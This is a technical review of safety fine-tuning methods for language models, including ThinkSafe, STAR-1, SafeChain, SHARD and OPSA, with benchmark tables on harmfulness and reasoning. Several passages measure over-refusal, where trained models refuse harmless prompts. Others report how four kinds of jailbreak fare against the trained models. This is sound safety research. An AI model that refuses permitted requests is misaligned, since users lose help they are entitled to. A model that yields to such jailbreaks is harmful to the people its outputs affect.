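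Xie and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the distance between the data and the model. As they added original safety examples to the training data, the model's MATH-500 answers became less accurate and less similar to its answers before training. Replacing the originals with rewrites had the opposite effect. But this evidence is partly circular, like Yang and colleagues' AdvBench comparison, because a model that can no longer solve a problem will answer it differently. The results also seem unstable, since accuracy after training on 600 original examples was 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other.

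The size of the drop may also depend partly on answer format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 19.2% on MATH-500 in the same evaluation, whereas Khan and colleagues measured 60.2% for a Qwen2.5 model less than half its size. If the evaluation marks correct answers wrong because of their layout, some of the measured loss in reasoning is a change in visible style.

The loss of reasoning ability disappeared when Xie and colleagues trained the model on the DirectRefusal rewrites using QLoRA, a low-memory version of LoRA, and a learning rate five times smaller. The model scored 98.7% on safety and 59.2% on reasoning, the latter slightly above the untrained model's score. Training on the original answers with the same settings also preserved reasoning, but none of the three safety scores changed, so that run may have had no effect on the model.

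### Style or distance

Other evidence favours the rule from Shenfeld and colleagues that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* finds that off-policy fine-tuning substantially changes both a model's outputs and its internal representations, and that on-policy training protects other abilities whether or not it uses rewards.

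De la Fuente and Conmy found a closer link between surprisal and the loss of reasoning ability than the LessWrong study did. In their experiments on animal welfare and self-preservation, they had more models rewrite the same first answers and trained the student, Qwen3.5-4B, on each set. The student scored about 73% on GPQA before training. It scored 67% to 69% after training on its own rewrites or those of Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, and 57% to 60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Scores fell as the rewrites' surprisal under the student increased. However, a related model probably shares the student's reasoning style as well as producing text with lower surprisal, so either could explain the result.

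The same work's results only partly fit the LessWrong study's findings about which abilities suffer. Who wrote the rewrites had no clear effect on MMLU scores, which is consistent with those findings. But students also lost about the same amount of accuracy on 400 competition maths problems whoever had written the rewrites, where the LessWrong findings suggest a difference.

De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers, with reasoning, that Claude Opus had written from a particular philosophical viewpoint, and its GPQA accuracy fell from 70% to 48%. In a version of the experiment that updated all the parameters, the model gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, down from 98% before training. It tended to leave the harder questions unanswered, and a longer limit on its answers would not have helped. It was also less accurate than the original model on the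 questions it did finish.

Mixing in 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to general prompts reduced the loss of reasoning ability, and GPQA accuracy was 68.7%. In a separate comparison, training with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts led to an accuracy of 38.9%, against 71.7% with Qwen's own, so extra general data was not enough by itself. The Sonnet result comes from a single training run, but the gap is very large.

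In another experiment, they excluded from the loss the 5% of Claude's tokens to which Qwen3-32B assigned the lowest probability. GPQA accuracy rose from 48% to 63%. This supports the distance view, because a small share of very improbable tokens caused much of the drop in accuracy. But those tokens may also be the few connecting words where Zhang, Liu and colleagues found most of the differences in style. A word like "wait" or "alternatively" can lead the model to recheck a step, so changing when it appears changes how the model reasons.

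The two explanations therefore overlap. They differ on whether all improbable tokens do harm or mainly those that direct the reasoning. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tried to separate them. Their method, TESSY, has a student model and a teacher model take turns writing each training example. The student, Qwen3-8B, writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, writes the parts that solve the problem. Each model writes up to 20 tokens per turn, and a small classifier then cuts the text at the point where it stops being the kind that model is meant to write. When the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer.

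They trained Qwen3-8B on answers to 80,000 programming questions. LiveCodeBench and OJBench test programming, GPQA tests science and AIME tests maths.

| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.1 | 18.8 | 60.2 | 76.7 |
| Teacher | 41.3 | 8.7 | 55.8 | 76.9 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's answer | 47.9 | 12.5 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
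| Student's reasoning, teacher's answer | 35.3 | 14.0 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Student, guided by teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 72.0 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 25.4 | 59.3 | 80.4 |

TESSY's gains suggest that a student learns a teacher's solutions better without the teacher's connecting phrases. The GPQA scores also fit the LessWrong explanation, since they fell clearly only when the teacher wrote all of the reasoning. The programming scores fit it less well, because the largest drop on LiveCodeBench came when the student wrote the reasoning and the teacher wrote only the final answer. AIME scores did not fall when the teacher wrote everything, so an unfamiliar style does not always damage long reasoning. When the student wrote all the text with the teacher's answer as a guide, its scores fell on both programming tests and on AIME, much as plain rewriting had lowered Qwen3-4B's code score.

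The strength of training also affects how much ability a model loses, as the Self-SFT results showed. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that a smaller learning rate can prevent much of the loss in general capabilities while the model learns the new task about as well, though some loss remains in some cases.

On safety data, TESSY could fail in the same way as DASD. In a refusal, "I can't help with that" is a stock phrase that also expresses the decision to refuse, so a classifier that treated it as style would leave that decision to the unsafe student.

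## Safety answers written by the model itself or by a teacher

An unsafe model seldom refuses unless prompted to, so a developer who wants to train it on its own refusals must first get it to write some. Rewriting doesn't solve this, because it starts from a safe answer that somebody else has already written. If the only answer on file is the flagged list of poisons, the rewrite will list poisons too, in the chatbot's usual style. Xie and colleagues could use rewriting for safety training because they started from published refusals.

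Lee and colleagues designed ThinkSafe for prompts with no safe answer to rewrite. They released it in January 2026 and later revised it. Their experiments compare a model's own safety answers with those of several teachers and are the most direct test so far of whether it matters who writes the answers.

### How ThinkSafe builds its training set

ThinkSafe takes its prompts from the SafeChain dataset and uses refusal steering only on the harmful ones. The frozen copy of the model answers every prompt once. It answers the harmless ones without any instruction, because the developer wants to keep its ordinary behaviour on them. The safety guard, Llama-Guard-3, checks every answer. The model then trains with LoRA for three passes on a fixed dataset of the accepted answers.

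When the models were instructed to refuse, the guard rejected only 4.84% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to harmful prompts and 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's. Without that instruction, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 35% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. These results support the assumption behind refusal steering, that a model can often refuse requests it would normally comply with.

With Qwen3-0.6B, putting the instruction after the prompt worked about as well as putting it before. Asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing led to a less safe model. Reasoning scores were similar with all four versions of the instruction.

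### Three datasets from other sources

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to make reasoning models safer without shortening their reasoning, using a DeepSeek-R1 model as the teacher. According to Lee and colleagues, the procedure samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if the guard accepts all five.

Jiang and colleagues chose Llama-Guard after comparing four automatic judges with human labels on 272 answers from reasoning models. It agreed with the labels most often of the four, but still only 88.2% of the time. A search for stock refusal phrases agreed 70.2% of the time.

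Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, aimed for a small, high-quality dataset. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They then wrote a safety policy for each of eight categories of harm and gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the relevant policy. GPT-4o scored the answers for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 answers got full marks on all three, and the researchers removed answers from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

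STAR-1 and ThinkSafe both use guidance to get better answers, then leave that guidance out of the student's training data. STAR-1 gives a safety policy to a teacher, while ThinkSafe gives the student itself an instruction to refuse. STAR-1's prompts are all harmful, so its dataset has no examples of when the student should help.

DirectRefusal adds its short, fixed reasoning to existing refusals, which teaches the model to refuse without thinking about the request.

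### Results on seven models

Lee and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models and three R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's reasoning. The first number in each table cell is a safety average, where lower is better. It is the mean of four percentages: harmful answers on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest. The second number is the average score on four reasoning tests, where higher is better.

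| Model | Before training | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.22 / 44.95 | 43.89 / 40.62 | 45.27 / 39.86 | 41.92 / 41.69 | 29.65 / 43.97 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.27 / 64.87 | 35.41 / 63.98 | 37.58 / 60.93 | 25.61 / 65.02 | 17.38 / 64.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 / 74.47 | 26.11 / 74.29 | 31.64 / 73.93 | 20.36 / 74.62 | 5.05 / 77.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 / 76.08 | 23.00 / 77.98 | 29.44 / 78.68 | 15.44 / 78.59 | 4.50 / 78.42 |
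| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.24 / 53.77 | 51.93 / 52.87 | 45.83 / 53.54 | 47.66 / 52.20 | 42.20 / 57.30 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.73 / 69.18 | 44.92 / 67.64 | 37.97 / 69.30 | 38.02 / 68.19 | 29.46 / 69.61 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.11 / 67.68 | 28.91 / 62.94 | 33.73 / 64.07 | 13.59 / 64.51 | 19.09 / 67.57 |

ThinkSafe had the best safety average on six of the seven models. On Qwen3-4B, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 38.21% to 9.63%, and the reasoning average rose by almost three points. The safety average also fell on larger models, from 17.44 to 3.04 on Qwen3-14B and from 19.72 to 5.58 on Qwen3-32B, and neither model's reasoning average changed by more than half a point.

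The exception was R1-Distill-8B, which was safer when trained with STAR-1 than with ThinkSafe. STAR-1's lead in preventing harm was larger than the averages suggest. The model gave harmful answers to 3.5% of StrongReject's requests with STAR-1, compared with 26.5% with ThinkSafe. But with STAR-1 it also refused 12% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% with ThinkSafe, and scored three points lower on reasoning. The guard had accepted over 99% of this model's own steered refusals, so a shortage of safe targets doesn't explain why ThinkSafe was less safe here.

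SafeChain made all four Qwen3 models more likely to give harmful answers on StrongReject, raising the rate on Qwen3-8B from 4.5% to 39%. One possible reason is that the teacher had no instruction to refuse, so many of its accepted answers may have engaged with a harmful request in a harmless way. A student trained on these answers could learn to engage with such requests without learning which details to leave out.

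Teacher data did not always damage reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, both SafeChain and STAR-1 raised the reasoning average slightly more than ThinkSafe did. But DirectRefusal raised it too, and its fixed refusals are very unlikely to have taught the model science or maths. Much of the gain came from GPQA, where the untrained model scored 50.7% and every trained version scored above 57%. The untrained model may have lost marks for reasons other than ability, such as answer format.

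SafeChain also lowered scores on the hardest maths, which the averages don't show. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, all six Qwen3 models, including the 14B and 32B versions, lost between 4 and 10 points with SafeChain and never more than 2 with ThinkSafe. This comparison is more informative than most because the two methods use the same prompts and the same number of passes. It also fits the LessWrong researchers' finding that another model's answers harm long reasoning most. The pattern was weaker in the R1-Distill models, where SafeChain raised one AIME score, left one almost unchanged and lowered one by six points. These models had already learned from R1's reasoning, so SafeChain's style may have differed less from their own.

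### What differed besides the author

The amount of training varied widely. STAR-1 and DirectRefusal each had 1,000 examples and five passes, while ThinkSafe had nearly 40,000 examples and three passes on the Qwen3 models. With eight examples per update, that is about 625 updates for each of the two smaller datasets and roughly 15,000 for ThinkSafe.

Lee and colleagues checked the effect of the amount of data and the choice of prompts for one other method, SafePath, which trains a model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the answer untrained. With its usual 400 examples, SafePath gave Qwen3-8B a safety average of 20.65. With ThinkSafe's prompts, the average was 11.50, compared with 4.50 for ThinkSafe. More than half of the original gap between the two methods therefore came from the amount of data or the choice of prompts. Lee and colleagues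 did not run the same check for STAR-1 or DirectRefusal.

STAR-1 also did far better in the experiments of its creators, Wang and colleagues, than in those of Lee and colleagues. Wang's group updated all the model's parameters, with 128 examples per update, whereas Lee's group used LoRA. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on StrongReject in each set of experiments.

| Model | Wang and colleagues: before | Wang and colleagues: after STAR-1 | Lee and colleagues: before | Lee and colleagues: after STAR-1 |
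|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 81.8 | 6.7 | 82.1 | 77.0 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 63.9 | 1.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |

The two groups may have sampled answers differently during testing, but their figures before training nearly match, so the difference in training is the likelier cause of the gap. Full training on STAR-1 also reduced reasoning ability fairly little. R1-Distill-7B's average on five tests fell from 60.4 to 57.4, and the average drop across five models was 1.1 points.

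Teacher-written answers can make a model very safe with modest drawbacks. After ThinkSafe's lighter training, R1-Distill-7B still gave harmful answers to 42% of StrongReject's requests. A fair comparison would apply both training methods to both self-written and teacher-written answers. It would also count refusals of harmless prompts, which might rise when a model is trained heavily on harmful prompts alone.

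There is also a risk of circularity, because Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged the answers to harmful requests in the tests. Lee and colleagues got almost the same results when they repeated the experiment with a different filter, WildGuard. This is only weak evidence against circularity, because Llama-Guard-3 had rejected just 0.35% of Qwen3-4B's steered refusals, so changing the filter could hardly change that model's data. Llama-Guard-3 also remained the judge, and if it wrongly accepts certain harmful answers, the trained model would still look safer than it is.

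### Swapping authors between two models

Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test that changed only which model wrote the answers. They used refusal steering to build one dataset with Qwen3-1.7B and another with R1-Distill-1.5B, then trained each model on the other's data. The two models are similarly small, so model size could not explain much of the result.

Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on the DeepSeek model's answers, but by only half a point after training on its own. Imitation of a weaker model might explain some of the larger drop, but Qwen fell from 64.87 to about 42, well below the DeepSeek model's average of 53.77. This fits the LessWrong researchers' explanation of such losses.

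However, the DeepSeek model's safety average improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's data and by only 8 points with its own. Similarly, when Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's R1-Distill-7B exchanged answers, R1-Distill-7B's safety average improved by 25.3 points with Qwen's answers and by 14.3 with its own. Both models lost reasoning ability when they trained on the other's answers. For the DeepSeek models, the better source of answers therefore depended on whether the developer cared more about safety or reasoning.

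The same study also tried larger teachers from the student's own family. It divided the reasoning gain by the safety gain, and by this ratio R1-Distill-1.5B did better with its own answers than with those of the 7B or 8B model. The ratio is hard to interpret because a dataset that barely improves safety can score well. A gain of one point in each gives a ratio of 1, while a gain of three points in reasoning and ten in safety gives 0.3.

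### Why filtering without the instruction failed

Sampling without the instruction and keeping the safe answers would, in principle, give the safe targets closest to the model's own output. Lee and colleagues tried this with SafeChain's strict rule, sampling five answers per prompt and keeping one at random only if the guard accepted all five. On Qwen3-8B, the safety average (lower is safer) rose slightly, from 19.6 before training to 21.3 after it, compared with 4.5 for ThinkSafe.

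The rule fails because it discards the prompts that the model most needs to learn from. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability $a$, and the five samples are independent, the chance of keeping that prompt is

$$P(\text{keep}) = a^5$$

This is 0.59 when $a$ is 0.9 and 0.0003 when $a$ is 0.2. From 1,000 prompts of each kind, a developer would keep about 590 of those the model already handles well and probably none of those it usually gets wrong. The dog question from the earlier example, which the chatbot answered safely 30 times in 100, would be kept about once in 400 attempts.

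A looser rule would keep many more of the difficult prompts. Suppose the developer samples five answers and keeps any safe one. The chance of keeping the prompt is then

$$P(\text{keep}) = 1-(1-a)^5$$

which is 0.67 when $a$ is 0.2 and 0.83 for the dog question. The strict rule has a plausible purpose, since a prompt with five accepted answers is less likely to depend on a mistake by the guard. But it makes the experiment a poor test of refusal steering. ThinkSafe needs only one accepted answer per prompt, so the comparison changes both the instruction and the strictness of the filter. Qwen3-8B gave acceptable answers to about 65% of HarmBench's requests before training, which suggests that a looser filter could have collected plenty of unsteered refusals.

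The experiment also suggests that authorship accounts for about a third of ThinkSafe's advantage over SafeChain on Qwen3-8B. SafeChain, which applies the same strict rule to a teacher's answers, gave the model a safety average of 29.4. Using the model's own answers under that rule lowered it to 21.3, and adding the instruction while relaxing the rule lowered it to 4.5. The other two thirds of the advantage therefore came from how the researchers obtained and selected the answers. The split is approximate because the strict rule keeps different prompts depending on who wrote the answers.

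### Removing the reasoning from refusals

Self-written targets can also fail when the refusals omit reasoning. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning from the refusals each model had written but kept it in the model's own answers to harmless prompts. R1-Distill-7B's safety average rose from 29.5 to 44.4, about where it had been before any safety training. R1-Distill-8B's rose from 19.1 to 33.7, and its reasoning average fell from 67.6 to 64.1. Qwen3-4B's reasoning average fell from 77.2 to 57.8.

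Qwen3-0.6B was a partial exception. Its safety average improved slightly, from 29.6 to 27.0, while its reasoning average fell by two points.

These results seem to conflict with an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that R1 models became safer, without extra training, when forced to skip their reasoning on harmful requests. In more than a fifth of the StrongReject answers they examined, the reasoning was unsafe but the final answer was safe. In another 35%, both were unsafe, so skipping the reasoning removes a good deal of harmful text.

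The two experiments differ in whether the model can reason about a new request. Jiang and colleagues prevented it from reasoning. After training on the shortened refusals, the model can still reason, but all the reasoning in its training data leads to a helpful answer. If it starts to think about the dog question instead of refusing at once, it has no example of reasoning that ends in refusal. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that switching between thinking and not thinking may disrupt the model's reasoning habits. Their experiment does not test either explanation.

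### Self-written answers that also help

Refusal steering can make a model curt. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) uses a model's own answers to teach it to respond more usefully. The method identifies a legitimate need behind a sensitive request and trains the model to meet that need safely.

First, the model rewrites the user's question, following guidelines based partly on John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. In the dog example, it might turn the question about the treat into "How can I get my neighbour's dog to stop barking at night without hurting it?" The model then reads both questions and its first answer, and writes a new answer. A judge, Gemma-4-31B, compares the two answers, and the new one becomes a training target only if the judge rates it more helpful. Finally, the model trains on the user's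 original question paired with the new answer, so that it can respond this way without the intermediate steps.

The revision step mattered most. When the researchers removed it and used the model's direct answer to the rewritten question, the judge preferred Qwen3.5-9B's original answers on 75% of one set of prompts. Removing the guidelines or the rewritten question had much smaller effects.

Manoranjan and colleagues trained each of seven models on its own revised answers and, separately, on answers that Qwen3.5-122B produced by the same procedure. The table shows how often the judge found the trained model's answer more or less helpful than its answer before training. The remaining comparisons were ties.

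| Model | Own answers: better | Own answers: worse | Teacher's answers: better | Teacher's answers: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.7 | 9.1 | 83.4 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1 | 16.4 | 57.9 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.0 | 8.4 | 63.8 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.4 | 23.0 | 58.1 | 27.1 |
| Phi-4 | 64.5 | 19.2 | 74.2 | 18.6 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.4 | 54.3 | 40.0 | 55.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 41.3 |

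Self-written answers worked better for both Llama models and both Qwen models. This was true of Qwen3.5-9B even though the teacher belonged to the same family and so probably wrote in a similar style. Phi-4 and Mistral 7B did better with the teacher's answers, although the paper's text contradicts its detailed results by counting Phi-4 among the successes for self-written data. Mistral 24B got worse with either source.

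Even before training, Mistral 7B tended to repeat its first answer when asked to revise it, and the judge usually preferred the original to the revision. A model like this has few good answers of its own to learn from, and the teacher's answers gave it better ones to copy.

Gemma-4-31B both selected the training answers and judged the results, so the models may have learned its preferences. The researchers therefore had two other judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5, evaluate four of the models. These judges agreed with Gemma on helpfulness in about 91% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and in 74% to 79% for Phi-4 and Qwen3.5-27B. They disagreed mostly because some judges declared ties more readily than others.

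The gain in helpfulness did not seem to make the answers less safe. Gemma judged the new and old answers equally harmless in at least 91% of comparisons for every model trained on its own answers. For six of the models, Llama-Guard-3 also rated between 91.5% and 100% of the new answers as safe. On HarmBench, the trained Qwen models complied with at most 1% of harmful requests, but Llama-3.3-70B complied with 24% and Mistral 7B with 39%. Manoranjan and colleagues attribute the high rates to weaknesses the models already had. But they report HarmBench rates only for the trained models, so it is unclear whether training on more helpful answers made those weaknesses worse.

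## Training on the model's current answers

ThinkSafe trains a model on answers it wrote itself, but these answers are still off-policy because the model wrote them before training and under an instruction to refuse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch between these answers and the model's current ones grows as training changes the model.

A stored set of refusals also leaves out the model's own mistakes. Suppose that, without the instruction, the chatbot in the dog example begins with "Sure" nine times in ten. The stored refusals begin in other ways, so they teach the chatbot to start differently, but not what to write once it has started with "Sure". On-policy training covers those cases because it corrects the chatbot's own attempts.

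### The first tokens of an attempt

In on-policy self-distillation, the current model (the student) answers the prompt unaided, and a frozen copy with a private safety instruction (the teacher) scores the answer token by token. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

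Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the student's answer, $c$ is the private instruction, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the teacher's and student's parameters, respectively.

The table gives invented probabilities for an attempt at the dog question that begins "Sure, here are". It treats all unlisted tokens as a single token.

| Text so far | Student | Teacher | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Sure" 0.90, "I" 0.05 | "Sure" 0.05, "I" 0.90 | 2.46 |
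| "Sure," | "here" 0.85, "but" 0.01 | "here" 0.40, "but" 0.45 | 1.42 |
| "Sure, here" | "are" 0.95 | "are" 0.93 | 0.004 |

Training pushes each token's raw score by the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. At the first position, it pushes "I" up by 0.85 and "Sure" down by 0.85. Ordinary fine-tuning on a stored refusal that begins with "I" would push "I" up by 0.95, so the two methods have almost the same effect at this position.

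At the next position, the stored refusal continues from "I", while the student's attempt continues from "Sure". Training on the attempt makes "but" more likely after "Sure", so the chatbot learns to recover from a bad start. At "are", the two copies of the model make nearly the same predictions, so training changes almost nothing.

After enough updates, the chatbot rarely opens with "Sure", and its new attempts show its remaining faults. But the teacher's corrections can also fail. If an attempt already begins "Sure, here are three poisons:", the teacher may assign most of the probability to the name of a poison next, despite its instruction, because a list usually follows a colon.

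### OPSA and the start of the answer

Fu and colleagues released OPSA, their version of the method, in May 2026. They adapted it from earlier work on reasoning, in which the teacher's private text is a verified solution to the problem. In OPSA, the private text is an instruction that depends on the type of prompt. For harmful prompts, the teacher must refuse and may not offer safer versions, academic discussion or partial help. For harmless prompts, it must answer directly, without refusing or adding warnings. In the dog example, this teacher would give a short refusal and leave out the advice about keeping a log and calling the council.

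To find where the teacher's corrections fall, the researchers sampled 500 answers to harmful prompts from Qwen3-0.6B before any safety training. At each token, they measured the divergence between the model with and without the private instruction. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about the 30th. It was largest at openings such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks that mark bold text.

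Fu and colleagues then repeated the measurement with trained students. A model trained with ThinkSafe still differed substantially from the teacher, including at the start of the answer, and one trained with OPSA differed less. They take this as support for their criticism of the ordinary loss. However, OPSA trains a model to match this same teacher, whereas ThinkSafe uses a different instruction and never compares the model with the teacher's probabilities. The OPSA model would probably be closer to the teacher even if the start of the answer had no special importance.

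*EOPSA* (September 2026) tests more directly how much the start of an attempt matters. Its baseline, on-policy self-distillation on attempts of up to 4,096 tokens, raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-1.7B handled safely from 54.4% to 83.5%. With every attempt cut off after 32 tokens, the share still rose to 80.3%, about nine tenths of the baseline's gain.

### Choosing the teacher's instruction

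A verified solution reliably gives a teacher an advantage in maths, but no instruction guarantees a safe teacher. If the teacher would also list poisons, its probabilities cannot correct the student. Fu and colleagues therefore test each candidate instruction before training by its teacher flip rate:

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c) = \frac{\text{harmful prompts answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with } c}{\text{all harmful prompts}}$$

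They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates that varied in strength, length, framing, detail and the kind of refusal requested. They trained three small models with each of three candidates, using 96 harmful prompts and between 96 and 960 harmless ones. The table gives the flip rate, then the safety score after training. The score is 100 minus the average of five percentages: harmful answers on three tests and refusals of harmless prompts on two.

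| Instruction | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | R1-Distill-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mild sentence | 11.0 / 64.2 | 19.0 / 78.6 | 9.0 / 61.0 |
| Firm, asks for a short refusal | 71.3 / 81.9 | 58.0 / 87.3 | 35.0 / 70.5 |
| Strict, forbids any partial help | 77.5 / 84.4 | 66.3 / 88.4 | 54.3 / 73.0 |

In every model, instructions with higher flip rates also had higher scores. With three instructions, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six for any one model, but the gap between the mild instruction and the other two is large. The flip rate seems useful for rejecting a weak instruction but less useful for comparing two strong ones.

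Fu and colleagues also report that refusals of harmless prompts did not rise with the flip rate, but their detailed results contradict this. On WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak data, Qwen3-1.7B refused almost none after training with the mild instruction, 9% with the firm one and 19% with the strict one. The other two models also refused many more harmless prompts with the firm or strict instruction than with the mild one. The flip rate covers only harmful prompts, so a developer who chooses an instruction by flip rate alone won't detect over-refusal.

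### OPSA compared with ThinkSafe

For the main experiment, Fu and colleagues used the strict instruction and all 40,000 SafeChain prompts. They trained each model separately on SafeChain's answers, with ThinkSafe and with OPSA, updating all parameters each time. This provides part of the comparison that the ThinkSafe study lacked.

The table gives the safety score and the average on five tests of maths, science and programming. Higher is better for both.

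| Model | Before training | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 51.7 | 71.0 / 39.1 | 82.7 / 44.3 | 88.2 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 71.4 | 75.2 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 67.8 | 92.9 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 84.0 | 79.3 / 84.3 | 96.1 / 83.3 | 96.4 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 61.2 | 68.3 / 59.8 | 69.2 / 57.6 | 78.1 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 73.0 | 78.9 / 69.5 | 90.8 / 71.1 | 93.1 / 71.8 |

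OPSA beat ThinkSafe on both measures in all five models, by an average of 4.00 points in safety and 3.04 in reasoning. The safety gain was largest on R1-Distill-1.5B and almost zero on Qwen3-8B, which ThinkSafe had already made very safe. Replacing SafeChain's teacher-written answers with ThinkSafe's self-written ones raised reasoning scores by only about one point on average and lowered them in two models.

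Much of the reasoning gain comes from one programming test, HumanEval, where OPSA's average lead was 8.7 points. Without it, OPSA's lead in reasoning falls to 1.6 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and each model attempted each problem once, so scores vary a good deal by chance. OPSA's 4.5-point lead on the GPQA science questions is firmer evidence because each model answered every question eight times.

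The safety score also improved despite a large rise in over-refusal by Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused none of the harmless WildBenign prompts before training, 7.62% after ThinkSafe and 20.79% after OPSA. The score improved because harmful answers fell from 13.8% to 3.9% on average. The other four models refused fewer WildBenign prompts after OPSA than after ThinkSafe, and Qwen3-0.6B refused 7.62% instead of 24.44%. The private instruction to help with harmless prompts may have caused some of this improvement, but it did not prevent over-refusal by Qwen3-1.7B.

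OPSA's advantage did not depend on a large dataset. With a tenth of the prompts, its safety score was 8.3 points higher than ThinkSafe's on Qwen3-0.6B and 5.5 points higher on R1-Distill-1.5B. The researchers also varied the number of harmful prompts from 8 to 128 and the proportion of harmless ones. OPSA had the higher score in all 24 combinations on the Qwen model and in 22 of 24 on the R1 model.

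### Resistance to jailbreaks

Fu and colleagues tested the five models against four kinds of jailbreak (deliberate attempts to get around a model's safety training). The attacks' mean success rate was lower with OPSA than with ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 comparisons. OPSA did best against attacks that manipulate the start of the model's answer, and lowered their success rate in every model. This is expected, because OPSA trains on the model's own bad starts.

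Attackers who kept revising a request based on the model's replies succeeded less often after OPSA than after ThinkSafe in two models, and more often in three. An attacker with many attempts can succeed often even when the average success rate is low. With Qwen3-8B after OPSA, prompts written by people succeeded less than 1% of the time, but at least one of them worked for 62% of the harmful requests, compared with 91% after ThinkSafe.

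*EOPSA* reports a less favourable result for OPSA. Qwen3-4B resisted an average of 85.7% of attacks after OPSA and 91.0% after ThinkSafe, across three automated attack methods with 100 harmful prompts. Each model was trained with the settings from its method's original release, so the amount and kind of training differed.

### Current answers or a different loss?

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe to on-policy training, but the two methods differ in several other ways. ThinkSafe raises the probability of one stored token at each position, while OPSA trains the model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. OPSA also uses a stricter refusal instruction, gives the teacher a second instruction for harmless prompts, and does not filter answers. Any of these differences could have improved the results.

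A cleaner test would be to store the original model's unguided attempts and apply OPSA's loss to them, with the same teacher and instructions. The only difference from OPSA would be that the attempts were old. If that version did as well as OPSA, sampling new answers would be unnecessary.

Lee and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They kept ThinkSafe's fixed dataset but changed the loss on harmless prompts. For these prompts, they minimised the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one over the whole vocabulary, at every position in the stored answers, instead of raising the probability of each stored token. They kept the ordinary loss for harmful prompts.

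ThinkSafe compares this version with GRPO and on-policy self-distillation on Qwen3-0.6B. The GRPO run rewarded answers for safety and correct format. The safety average is the one from the ThinkSafe experiments, where lower is better. The hours for the ThinkSafe versions include the time spent generating the data.

| Training | Safety average | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | 29.65 | 43.97 | 3.05 |
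| ThinkSafe with the KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

Training on the fixed dataset with the KL term produced a safer model than on-policy self-distillation did. The two models had almost the same reasoning score, and training on the fixed dataset took less than a tenth of the time. The on-policy methods take longer because the model has to write new answers, one token at a time, throughout training.

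Ordinary training on stored answers shifts a model even when it already behaves as the developer wants, as in the Thinking Machines experiment. The KL term probably helps because it compares whole distributions, so it starts at zero and pulls the trained model back only when it drifts from the original. This explains the better reasoning score more easily than the better safety average, since the loss on harmful prompts did not change.

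GRPO's result shows that training on the model's current answers is not enough for safety. After 21 hours of training on fresh answers, the GRPO model was still less safe than the ThinkSafe model. GRPO gives a whole answer one reward, so it cannot single out the "Sure" that led the model to comply. If all the sampled answers to a prompt comply, their rewards are also likely to be similar, so the model has little to learn from.

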